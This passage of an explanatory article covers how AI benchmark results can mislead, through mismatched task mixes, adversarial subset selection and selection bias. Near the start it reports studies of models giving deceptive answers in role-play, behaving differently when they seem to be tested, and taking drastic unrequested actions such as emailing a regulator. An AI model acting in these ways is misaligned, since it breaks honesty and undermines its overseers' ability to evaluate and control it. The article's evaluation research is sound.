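*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), a study of honesty, found a larger change in ranking. The researchers used 371 role-play scenarios, many of which cast the model as someone with a reason to lie. They scored each prompt with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how closely the prompt resembled real use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote seven versions of each prompt that sounded more natural, and the researchers selected the one with the highest score, or the original if it scored at least as well. Other models classified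 the answers to the original and selected prompts as honest, deceptive or refused.

| Model | Deceptive answers, original | Deceptive answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 205 | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 234 | 147 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 291 | 281 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336 | 204 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 342 | 258 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 350 | 204 |

On the original prompts, GPT-OSS-20B gave fewer deceptive answers than three of the other models. After rewriting, it gave the most. On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points. (The abstract describes Claude's fall of 29 points as the largest, but the results show larger falls for Llama and Gemini.)

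Xiong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' awareness of being tested, but the rewriting changed the task as well as its realism. In one original prompt, the model has to play an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague, and write the employee's next line. In the new version, a user describes the same plan and asks the model what to say. A model that writes the employee's line is following role-play instructions, while one that answers the user is giving advice to a real person. The models' rankings differ between the two tasks, but the results don't show that realism is the reason.

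Ahlqvist and colleagues met a similar problem with Petri. They had a language model draft several versions of each step in a scenario, then revise them using the tested model's feedback on what looked unrealistic. With this method, concerning behaviour increased in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but decreased in GPT-5.5. The method therefore affects comparisons between models as well as their scores.

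The researchers traced this to what happened in the scenarios. In the original versions, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It tended to act this way when it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to drop the matter and could not reach anyone. The more realistic scenarios never combined these conditions. They more often buried a harmful request in routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 tended to comply. To judge which model is safer, an evaluator would need to know how common each situation is in real use, which a score for overall realism doesn't measure.

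### What these searches miss

Language models tend to propose the most obvious differences. For their 2023 study, Zhong and colleagues built pairs of text collections that differed in a way relevant to the user's goal and also in a more obvious way, such as being in English or French. GPT-4 identified the relevant difference in 27% of cases when it was given the goal and a second model checked its proposals. Today's models would probably do better, but checking the proposals doesn't remove the problem, because an obvious but irrelevant difference easily passes the check.

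Proposals can also combine several features. Pope and colleagues found that their pipeline favours long descriptions that mix tone, style and content, because each extra clue helps the second model tell the sources apart. A description such as "short, casual requests that don't say what should happen" might pass, but in *RealSWE* only the last part had a large effect. The 2022 system avoided this by cutting each proposal at the first comma or full stop.

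Rare features are easy to miss. If a type of request makes up 1% of real use and the model reads 20 real requests, there is an 82% chance that it will see none of that type. Larger confirmation sets don't help, because they test only the differences the model has already proposed. No search can find a type of task that is missing from both samples, such as work on client code that the company isn't allowed to examine.

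Kempf and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model trained to assume that its users are women. Both of their methods missed the assumption because it never appeared in the model's replies to their sample of WildChat prompts, few of which gave the model occasion to show it. They note that their measures assess only the differences a method finds, not those it misses. An evaluator can estimate how many a method misses by planting known differences in one of the samples and counting how many it finds, although a method that finds planted differences may still miss unknown ones.

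A fixed list of features also has gaps. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of their 65,536 features, and suggest that this may be because the developer had removed many harmful features. A safety team comparing hostile prompts with real requests might need those harmful features.

The model used to find differences may also miss the same things as the systems under test. If an assistant fails because it misses the ambiguity in a request, a similar model may not label the request as ambiguous either. None of these studies measures how often this happens, but the choice of model seems to affect the results. The probe used by Xiong and colleagues came from Llama 3.3 70B, which then showed the largest fall in deceptive answers, and they acknowledge that it may have had an advantage. In the Petri experiments, GPT-5.5's feedback mentioned the purpose of the scenario in about 9% of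 cases and Opus 4.8's in 49%, and scenarios revised with GPT-5.5's feedback drifted further from what they were meant to test.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by using models from several developers and having people label some of the tasks. A simple rule is more reliable than a model or a person for features that a program can count, such as links or the length of a request.

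## Choosing subsets of tasks that weaken or reverse a result

An adversarial search uses two systems' scores on each test task to find the mix of tasks that makes the reported result look worst. It needs no real tasks, so anyone with those scores can run it. Comparing test tasks with real ones, by contrast, can turn up many differences that don't affect which system wins.

Let dᵢ be A's score minus B's on task i. The published gap gives every task the same weight. An analyst replaces these with new weights wᵢ, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, and solves

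minimise Σ wᵢ·dᵢ over all allowed weights

Choosing a subset of tasks is a special case of reweighting them, in which some tasks get zero weight and the rest get equal weight. The meaning of a weakened or reversed result depends almost entirely on which weights the analyst allows.

### Lowering a score or reversing a gap

An analyst can also try to make one system's score as low as possible, but this may select different tasks. In the invented example, A's score is lowest on a test of only bug fixes, but A still wins that test by two points. A scores as high on explanations as on any other type of task, but loses by 15 points. A search for A's weakest tasks would miss this reversal because the tasks that are hard for A are also hard for B.

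### Why the search needs limits

With no limits, the analyst can put all the weight on a single task that B solved and A failed, and report that A trails by 100 points. Limiting how many tasks the analyst may delete doesn't help much. If A leads by 54 tasks out of 1,000, there must be at least 54 tasks that only A solved, and deleting 54 of them leaves a tie. So an analyst can always erase a lead of 5.4 points by deleting 5.4% of the tasks, whatever the tasks are about. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) warns more generally that if the distribution may change in any way, a very small change can usually flip the sign of a result.

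The number can be far smaller on leaderboards that rank models by people's votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top model. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the difference between two models' ratings, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking to confirm the change. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

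The Chatbot Arena result shows that the top two models were practically tied. It reveals little about the mix of tasks, because the two votes were selected for their outcomes, and nobody can predict how often "requests on which this model unexpectedly lost" will occur next month.

To learn about the mix of tasks, the analyst has to restrict the search to changes that could plausibly happen in real use. SASST, the procedure in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses the systems' results to choose between rules, but each rule can weight a task only by features known before the run, such as the length of the goal or the tools required. It also checks the chosen rule on separate tasks. The paper contrasts this approach with older slice-discovery tools such as Domino and Spotlight (both 2022), which look for coherent groups of errors. A rule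 based on such features can also sort real requests that no system has attempted yet.

The analyst can combine this restriction with a minimum size for the subset or a maximum distance from the original mix.

### Subsets of a minimum size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, measure how badly a model does on the worst part of a dataset that makes up at least a share α of the whole. Let Z be the features that define the parts, and Q_Z the distribution of those features in the test. A distribution S counts as an allowed subpopulation if some other distribution S′ satisfies

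Q_Z = a·S + (1 − a)·S′, for some a ≥ α

Here a is the share of the test that S makes up, and S′ is the rest. The worst-case loss is

W_α = max over allowed S of E_S[μ(Z)], where μ(Z) = E[ℓ(θ(X), Y) | Z]

X is a task, Y is its correct answer and θ(X) is the model's answer. The loss ℓ is the penalty for that answer, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. E stands for an average, so μ(Z) is the model's average loss on tasks with features Z, and E_S[μ(Z)] is the average of μ(Z) over the subpopulation S.

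Under this limit, no kind of task can count for more than 1/α times its weight in the test, or five times its weight when α is 20%. The worst case is then the average loss over the 20% of tasks with the highest μ(Z).

The same method works for a gap between two systems. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) applies it to the effect of a treatment, which is also a difference between two averages. With an α of 20%, the software company's analyst could take all the explanations, which are 6% of the test, and fill the other 14% with bug fixes, where A's lead is smaller than on features. A trails by 3.1 points on that subset, which is 30% explanations and 70% fixes.

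If it is hard to choose α in advance, the analyst can set the highest acceptable loss, ℓ̄, and calculate

α* = the smallest α for which W_α ≤ ℓ̄

Li and colleagues call this a *certificate of robustness*. It guarantees an acceptable average loss on every subpopulation that makes up at least α* of the data, so a smaller α* is better. For A's lead, the equivalent figure is about 46%. A does at least as well as B on any selection by type that contains more than 46% of the test, but B is ahead on some smaller selections.

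The guarantee covers real use only if α is small enough. In the example, explanations are about nine times as common in real use as in the test, so the real mix is an allowed subpopulation only if α is at most 11%. With α at 20%, the worst case is a deficit of 3.1 points, but A's real deficit is 5.8. An analyst who expects some kind of task to be ten times as common in real use as in the test should set α no higher than 10%.

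The result also depends on which features are in Z. μ(Z) is an average over all tasks with the same features, but each task usually provides only one result. If Z is so detailed that every task is unique, the "worst 20%" may just be the tasks on which the model did badly by chance. Li and colleagues deal with this by training a second model on part of the data to predict the loss from Z. They use its predictions to find the worst subpopulation in the rest of the data, and correct the estimate for the second model's errors.

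They tried the method on data from 4,788 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between people. Linear regression predicted the dose about as well as three other methods, even on the worst 5% of patients. But for every method, the error on small subpopulations was up to six times the average. This matters to a hospital even if its mix of patients never changes, because it still has to dose the patients in those subpopulations.

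In another test, they compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images from 2013 and earlier, the models' accuracy was nearly the same, at 59% to 61%. One model had the lowest average loss, but a different one, based on CLIP (a system trained on pairs of images and text), did best in the worst case. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. In Africa, where all four did worst, it scored 38% and the others 31% to 33%.

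The worst-case check on old images therefore identified the model that did best on new ones. But this is a single case, and the researchers had included the CLIP-based model because earlier work suggested it was robust. The check also finds a different worst subpopulation for each model, so to learn whether one model would lose to another on the same mix of images, the analyst has to apply the method to the difference between the two models' performance.

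### The smallest shift that erases a lead

Another approach is to calculate how far the mix of tasks has to shift before the lead disappears. In the example, A is ahead by 10 points on features and 2 on fixes, but behind by 15 on explanations. The test is 55% features, 39% fixes and 6% explanations, so A leads by 5.4 points overall.

Moving weight from features to explanations lowers A's lead fastest, because those two types have the highest and lowest gaps. Each point of weight that moves lowers the lead by 0.25 points, since the two gaps are 25 points apart. The smallest shift that erases the lead is therefore

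5.4 / 25 = 0.216, or about 22 points of weight

The new mix is about 33% features, 39% fixes and 28% explanations. The same calculation works for any number of types if the type with the highest gap has enough weight to give up. (The earlier figure of 31% explanations assumed that features and fixes shrink in proportion, which takes a shift of about 25 points.)

A stays ahead under every mix less than about 22 points away from the test's. Beyond that distance, the result depends on which task types gain weight. The real mix is 49 points away and puts B ahead by 5.8. But if 49 points moved from features to fixes instead, A would still lead by about 1.5. A large distance between the test and real use therefore does not prove that the ranking is wrong.

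Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure distance in a different way, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If rₖ is the share of type k in the new mix and qₖ its share in the test, the divergence is Σ rₖ·log(rₖ/qₖ). Their s-value is e raised to the power of minus the smallest divergence that brings the result to zero. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. For an average, it equals

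s = min over λ of Σ qₖ·exp(λ·dₖ)

For A's lead, s is about 0.78. By this measure, the closest mix that produces a tie is 31% features, 43% fixes and 26% explanations. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but add that the threshold should depend on how much change the analyst expects.

The s-value also depends heavily on whether the analyst can reweight single tasks by outcome or only whole types of task. Suppose A and B get different results on 36% of the test's tasks. If the analyst can reweight single tasks, the s-value rises from 0.78 to 0.996. Almost any modest lead would look fragile by that standard. Gupta and Rothenhäusler therefore also define a version in which only the distribution of a chosen feature can change.

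These calculations rely on the overall gap being an average of the gaps on each type of task, which isn't true for some common measures. One is AUROC, which can measure how well a method spots a model's errors. It is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. When an evaluation combines several types of task, the two answers may come from different types. A method that ranks answers well within each type can then do badly overall if its scores are generally higher on one type than another.

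*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compares 35 ways of estimating uncertainty on 11,019 answers from one language model to four sets of questions. In 66 comparisons, one method won on all four sets but lost under some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared after the researchers adjusted each method's scores to have a similar distribution on every set. An analyst using a measure like AUROC has to search over mixtures of tasks, because wins on each task type can't rule out a reversal.

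### A reassuring correlation that fails on most of the test

An adversarial search can also target a pattern across many models. Models that do better on data like their training data often also do better on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains why this pattern, called "accuracy on the line", can be falsely reassuring. It describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by looking for a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model could score well on the images it was built for but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

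Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search called OODSelect to find test examples on which the pattern fails. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which examples from elsewhere each one classified correctly. They then looked for a subset of a fixed size that minimises

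corr(accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on the subset)

where the correlation is across models. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. It may not find the worst subset.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these subsets.

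| Dataset | Examples from elsewhere | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 (tumours) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects in photos) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 (tumours) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
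| PACS (objects in sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray result is the most striking. The correlation was 0.86 across all the images from the new hospital but −0.60 on 77% of them, so the other 23% account for the positive correlation. A developer who relied on the overall figure would expect improvements on familiar images to carry over to the new hospital, but on the 77%, performance would tend to fall.

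Salaudeen and colleagues found that random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, while subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the search had not simply collected difficult or mislabelled images. They also measured the final correlations on models that the search had not used. For the X-rays, the pattern held, though less strongly, even when those models had a different kind of architecture. The selected images therefore favour weaker models fairly consistently. But the new models classified the same images, so these results don't show that new images of the same kind would have the same effect.

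It is also unclear what kind of X-ray the search selected. The selected X-rays showed certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, somewhat more often than the full set did (68% against 61%). This difference is real but far too small to define the subset. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, so the search is consistent, but the images may not share a feature a doctor could name. The researchers also asked models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the answers were unreliable.

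The pattern may also depend on the models. The researchers tested vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the dataset, and found positive correlations of 0.62 or more on the selected subsets. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, since the images may have been in those models' training data. So a subset found with one group of models may not mislead a buyer who is choosing from another group.

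### Writing new tasks

A search of existing tasks can't find a weakness that none of them tests. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, use a language model to write new ones. Their method, Adaptive Evaluations, has four main steps:

1. The tested model answers an existing set of questions.
2. A second model, the evaluator agent, reads a sample of right and wrong answers, often with the tested model's reasoning, and proposes a weakness, such as contract clauses with several exceptions.
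3. The agent writes a new question to test that idea.
4. A third model checks that the question is valid and difficult, and a separate filter rejects questions too similar to earlier ones.

The agent then uses the results to refine its idea and writes another question. The checking model rejected 40% to 70% of the proposed questions, depending on the subject, and the similarity filter removed another 20% to 50%.

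Brown and colleagues tried this in six areas, including law, online harassment and forecasting. In forecasting, they tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. The probability that A and B both happen should equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. On questions written by Llama 3.1 70B, models were about twice as inconsistent as on the original questions. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions instead, GPT-4o's inconsistency score rose from 0.33 to 0.62.

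So GPT-4o's score nearly doubled because a different model wrote the questions. A score on such questions depends on the question writer's skill and can't be read as a failure rate in use. Unlike a worst-case subpopulation, which makes up a known share of the test, newly written questions don't represent a share of any set of tasks. They are more useful for improving coverage, because they suggest kinds of task that the company can look for in its logs. Questions aimed at strong models were generally hard for weaker ones too, so many of the weaknesses are probably not specific to one model.

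The new questions may also be flawed. Twenty people checked 20 questions about common misconceptions. The majority agreed with the checking model every time, but on average the reviewers agreed with one another only 71% of the time. One published example asks about the shape of a falling raindrop and offers both "like a hamburger bun" and "different shapes" as answers. Large drops are bun-shaped and small ones are round, so either answer is defensible. A search for questions the tested model gets wrong will tend to collect flawed questions like this one unless the checks catch them.

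### When a reversal is evidence of bias

If a subset of tasks reverses a result, the result is *sensitive* to the mix of tasks. It is *biased* only if the test's mix differs from real use in a way that changes the gap between the systems' scores. Almost any test on which each system has some strengths will contain a reversing subset, even if the test is a perfect random sample of real use.

To find out whether there is bias, the analyst needs to know how common the subset's tasks are in real use. Let d_S be A's gap on the subset, d_R its gap on the remaining tasks and p the subset's share of real use. If the gaps within the two groups stay the same, then

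Gap in real use = p·d_S + (1 − p)·d_R

A and B are tied when p equals d_R / (d_R − d_S). For explanations, d_S is −15 and d_R is about 6.7, which gives the break-even share of 31% found earlier. The table shows how the 5.4-point lead in the test would change with the share of explanations in real use, if features and fixes keep the same ratio as in the test.

| Explanations in real use | A's lead in real use | The test's result |
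|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.2 | Understates A's lead |
| 6% | 5.4 | Correct |
| 20% | 2.3 | Overstates A's lead, right winner |
| 55% | −5.2 | Wrong winner |

The same subset reverses the result in every row. In the first row, an analyst who treated that subset as evidence of bias towards A would get the direction of the bias wrong.

The company can estimate the share by applying the subset's definition to a random sample of its requests. It should fix the definition before counting, because otherwise it may adjust the boundaries to get a more interesting answer. A small sample is often enough. If 110 of 200 requests ask for explanations, the estimated share is 55%, give or take 7 points, which is well above the break-even share. If 40 do, the estimate is 20%, give or take about 6 points, which is well below it. If 60 do, the estimate is 30%, and the company would need a larger sample to tell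 whether A is the better choice. These calculations treat the two gaps as known, but a test with few explanations may measure A's gap on them poorly.

Running both systems on some of the sampled requests would also show whether B's advantage on explanations holds in real use.

A search that picks tasks by their results may not give a company a definition of those tasks that it can apply to its own. Zheng and Yang reversed many near ties by selecting questions. They compared 250 of the questions that most consistently favoured some model families with 250 similar questions that did not. Two language models labelled both sets for ten yes-or-no features of their content, and none of the features reliably separated the sets. The reversals may be real, but a company can't tell from its logs which version of the benchmark is closer to its own use.

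When the subset does have a clear definition, the search can save a company from labeling its requests by dozens of features, which it may not have the time or permission to do. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest using each feature's s-value to find the features that could change the result, then collecting summary figures from the new setting for only those features and updating the estimate. The software company would learn that it needs to count requests for explanations but could ignore a feature such as programming language if A's lead is the same in every language.

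If nobody can estimate the share, the company can still publish the break-even figure and let each buyer judge which side of it they are on. The company could instead claim that A wins under every mix within some range, but it would have to justify that range. Movahhedrad and colleagues insist that the justification come from outside the results, because choosing a convenient range after seeing them changes the claim.

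A search that finds no reversal rules one out only among the mixes it covers. With three task types and a simple average, the calculation covers every possible mix. Searches through thousands of tasks usually rely on approximations, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can miss a reversal.

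## Telling real reversals from chance ones

A search that picks tasks by their results can find a reversal even when neither system has a weakness. Suppose systems A and B are equally good at all 50 types of task in a test. There are 20 tasks of each type, and the difference between their scores on a task has a standard deviation of 0.6. The measured gap on one type then has a standard error of 0.6/√20, or about 13.4 points. The lowest of 50 such gaps is on average about 2.25 standard errors below the true value of zero, so A will appear to trail by about 30 points on its worst type purely by chance.

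An ordinary significance test would not reveal the mistake. The usual 95% confidence interval for that type runs from about −56 to −4 points, which excludes zero. But the interval is valid only if the analyst chose the type before seeing the scores. With 50 types, there is a 72% chance that A trails "significantly" on at least one.

Requiring a larger subset doesn't solve the problem. If the analyst combines the ten worst types, A trails by about 18 points on 200 tasks, a fifth of the test. For 200 tasks chosen at random, that gap would be more than four standard errors. The larger subset looks more convincing than the single type, although A and B are still equally good at these tasks.

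Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, review the statistics of "double dipping", or using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. They simulated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for whichever candidate had scored highest. The intervals contained the candidate's true value 89% of the time when the signal was strong, but less than 1% of the time when there was no real signal. Double dipping is therefore most harmful when real differences are small, as they are between near-tied systems.

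One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance by the number of subsets examined. With 50 types, A would have to trail by about 44 points on a type for the result to be statistically significant. This works only if the analyst can list every subset the search considered. It also protects least when the search has gone wrong. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, corrected 90% intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when chance had put the wrong candidate first.

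### Testing the subset on separate tasks

A more general remedy is to search for the subset on a discovery set and test it on a confirmation set. In the example, each set would have ten tasks of each type. A would trail by about 43 points on the worst type in the discovery set, more than before because the samples are smaller. But A would be as likely to lead as to trail on the confirmation tasks of that type, because they played no part in the choice.

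The analyst has to write down the rule that defines the subset before looking at the confirmation results. Suppose the rule covers requests under 50 words that need a terminal. If the analyst later moves the limit to 60 words because the result looks better, the confirmation set has become part of the search.

All runs of a task have to go into the same set, just as near-copies do. Suppose A fails a particular bug fix every time. If the company splits those runs between the discovery and confirmation sets, the failure will appear in both, even if A handles other bugs of that type well.

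The analyst must also correct for the number of claims tested on the confirmation set. But readers often see only the claim that passed. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many unreported attempts there could be before a published lead is no longer statistically significant. They consider a developer that privately tests several versions of a model and submits the best, and cite earlier research showing that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, since testing identical versions adds no chances of a lucky result. In their example scenarios, 27 related versions raise the lead required for significance as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

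Yang and Chen also checked 394 leads of one model over the next-ranked model on a public leaderboard. All but three were too small to be significant even if the developer had made only one attempt. Overlapping subsets of tasks are also related to each other, so a search through 1,000 of them has fewer than 1,000 independent chances of producing a lucky result. An outsider who doesn't know which subsets were searched can't work out the number of independent chances.

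### The steps of SASST

Selection-Aware Semantic Stress Testing (SASST), the procedure by Xu and colleagues, combines these precautions. It defines subsets by features known before a run, and it covers two choices a team makes after seeing scores: which system is better, and which kinds of task most weaken its lead.

Let Q be the test distribution, which the paper calls P. A rule g gives each task W a score s_g(W) of zero or more, based on features such as the length of the goal or the tools required. Dividing by the average score over the test gives the task's new weight:

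ω_g(W) = s_g(W) / E_Q[s_g(W)]

For a simple comparison of success rates, let d(W) be the difference between the two systems' scores on task W. The gap under the new weights is then

Δ(g) = E_Q[ω_g(W) · d(W)]

The procedure has five steps:

1. The team fixes the systems, the list of planned claims, the rules that the search may consider and the limits on them. It then divides the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping all runs of a task together.
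2. For each claim, the search uses the discovery scores to find the permitted rule that most weakens the lead. The limits stop a rule from giving any task too much weight, reducing the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same precision) too far, or moving the mix of features too far from the original.
3. The team freezes the rule. To check its stability, the team resamples the discovery tasks, repeats the search and measures how well the resulting rules agree.
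4. The team applies the frozen rule to the confirmation tasks and checks again that enough tasks support it.
5. The team recalculates the gap on the confirmation tasks and sets a joint bound for all the planned claims.

A joint bound holds for all the planned claims at once 95% of the time, so a reader can safely single out the most striking one. It has to be wider to do this, which makes each claim harder to confirm. With ten claims and 40 confirmation tasks, the cautious version for small samples requires a result about 2.7 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.7 for a single claim.

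Each claim receives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The rule passes the checks, and the joint bound supports the claim |
| Not confirmed | The rule passes the checks, but the bound does not support the claim |
| Failed discovery | No rule meets the limits on the discovery tasks |
| Failed feasibility | Too few confirmation tasks support the frozen rule, or it breaks another limit |
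| Abstained | The team can estimate the gap, but the rule is too unstable to reuse |

The limits can exclude the mix of tasks that matters. In their study of agents, Xu and colleagues capped each task at five times its usual weight. That cap would exclude the software company's real mix, as would a minimum subset size of 20%. The limit on distance caused a similar problem in one of the paper's checks, in which the researchers planted a weakness on tasks with short goals. The search found the right rule 61% of the time without the limit and never with it.

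The method can also abstain when a weakness is real. In another check, the researchers took a model's results on 1,001 law questions and changed 70% of its correct answers to wrong ones within a group of 40 jurisprudence questions. The frozen rule gave a gap of −5.5 points on the confirmation tasks, with a 95% interval from −8.9 to −2.2. But repeated searches produced very different rules, so the verdict was "abstained". The team would know that something was wrong but could not reliably describe where.

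Even a confirmed claim is about Q, so the company would still have to find out how common such tasks are in real use.

### A gain that vanished

Xu and colleagues tried the full procedure on 80 tasks from τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a simulated user. They compared three ways of running the same small model, Qwen3-8B. ReAct, the baseline, alternates between reasoning and using tools. Plan + Verifier adds a plan and a check by a model, and Confirmation Gate asks for approval before irreversible actions. Each method ran twice on every task, for 480 episodes in total. The researchers put 40 tasks in each set.

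Plan + Verifier beat ReAct by 3.75 points on the discovery tasks, but there was no difference on the confirmation tasks. A team that had looked only at the discovery tasks might have adopted the more complicated workflow for no benefit.

The result is weak evidence about whether planning and verification help. Each workflow ran 80 times on the discovery tasks, so 3.75 points is a difference of three successes. The standard error on the confirmation tasks was 7.9 points, so the true effect could be a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. All three workflows failed in 65% of the task-and-run combinations, and those combinations can't show which workflow is best.

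The search for weaknesses did no better. The most stable rule scored 0.37, below the required 0.60. The researchers had chosen it because it seemed to weaken Plan + Verifier's lead, but under that rule Plan + Verifier led by 13 points on the confirmation tasks, with a standard error of 14. Of the ten planned claims, two were "not confirmed" and eight "abstained". A second study with Qwen2.5-7B favoured a different workflow, found different rules and also confirmed nothing. It used the same 80 tasks, so it is not an independent replication.

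Xu and colleagues tested SASST on simulated results with a planted weakness, because a procedure that never confirms anything would also avoid false alarms. With 200 confirmation tasks, the search chose the right rule in 92.1% of trials, and the confirmation step supported it in 70.1% of those, so SASST detected the weakness in 64.6% of trials overall. With no weakness present, it made at least one false claim in under 2% of trials. The 70.1% confirmation rate barely met the researchers' 70% requirement, and they describe the test as a diagnostic that reused earlier random seeds, not as fresh validation.

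### Comparing patterns with decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) directly estimates how large a difference chance can produce. Its procedure, JANUS, looks for kinds of task on which a single model fails unusually often. It uses a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether the input is long, and compares the model's error rates on tasks with and without each property.

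JANUS then creates *decoys* by shuffling the yes and no labels among the discovery tasks. A decoy covers as many tasks as the original property but has no connection with their content, so any difference in error rates is due to chance. Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys, and that R real properties and D decoys show a difference of at least τ. The estimated share of false findings among the R is

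(L/K) · D / R

JANUS uses the smallest τ that keeps this share at or below 10%. For example, with 10 properties and 200 decoys, six properties could go forward if no more than 12 decoys showed a difference of at least τ. Each of those properties must then show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the confirmation tasks.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in linked tables. The model failed 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved the long chains. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points on the discovery tasks. Only one stood out from the decoys, and its difference of 36 points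 shrank to 5 on the confirmation tasks.

Decoys had no advantage over standard methods in this study. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, also set to a 10% limit, selected the same six patterns and none on the public benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of simulated audits, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. On LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

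JANUS is simpler than SASST but narrower, because it checks a list that someone has already written, whereas SASST searches for a rule. JANUS also examines one model's errors, and a pattern in those errors may not affect which of two systems wins. An analyst could shuffle labels in the same way and calculate the gap between two systems instead, but Repantis and colleagues did not test this. JANUS does not guarantee a limit on false findings, while SASST's joint bounds have been proven for large samples.

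### When the winner was lucky

The search for a weakness usually starts with the highest-scoring candidate. Its lead may be partly luck, because the top score tends to reflect luck as well as ability, an effect known as the winner's curse.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score on the first half differed from its score on the other half by 2.4 points on average. To calculate a correction, they repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, picked the leader on each, and measured how much its score on the small set exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this excess down for the larger sample. The correction reduced the average error to 0.7 points.

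On SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of SWE-bench that developers had checked, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates that this was 0.9 points too high and places 13 of the 173 entries in the leading group. In 2025, 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score were smaller than 0.9 points. The largest correction, 3.9 points, was for a set of only 50 tasks. Halving the overestimate takes about four times as many tasks.

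Reporting only the best score favors the side that tries more options. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated two equally good systems on the same 500 questions. One developer tried 50 variants of its system and the other tried three, and each reported its best score. The developer that tried 50 scored higher 94% of the time.

Their remedy, SIREN, starts after the developer has finished searching and fixed a shortlist of variants. It splits a separate set of questions in two, using one part to give each variant a weight and the other to score the weighted mixture. It then repeats this with new splits and averages the results. Averaged over 2,000 simulated trials, SIREN's scores came within 0.4 points of the truth, although single scores varied by much more. SIREN never declared a winner, but its results are not directly comparable with the ordinary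 method's, because SIREN declared a winner only if the two confidence intervals did not overlap, while the ordinary method just compared scores.

SIREN also changes what the score describes. In the main experiments, a variant that scores 10 percentage points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the final score is close to the shortlist's average. A company that intends to deploy the best variant would want to know how well that variant performs.

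On real mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, the best variant's score exceeded the reference figure by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN stayed within 0.2. But the reference figure used SIREN's own weighting. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with fresh results for the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were 0.22 points for the best variant and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. The simulation shows that unequal searching can create a false winner, but these experiments give little evidence that SIREN is more accurate in practice.

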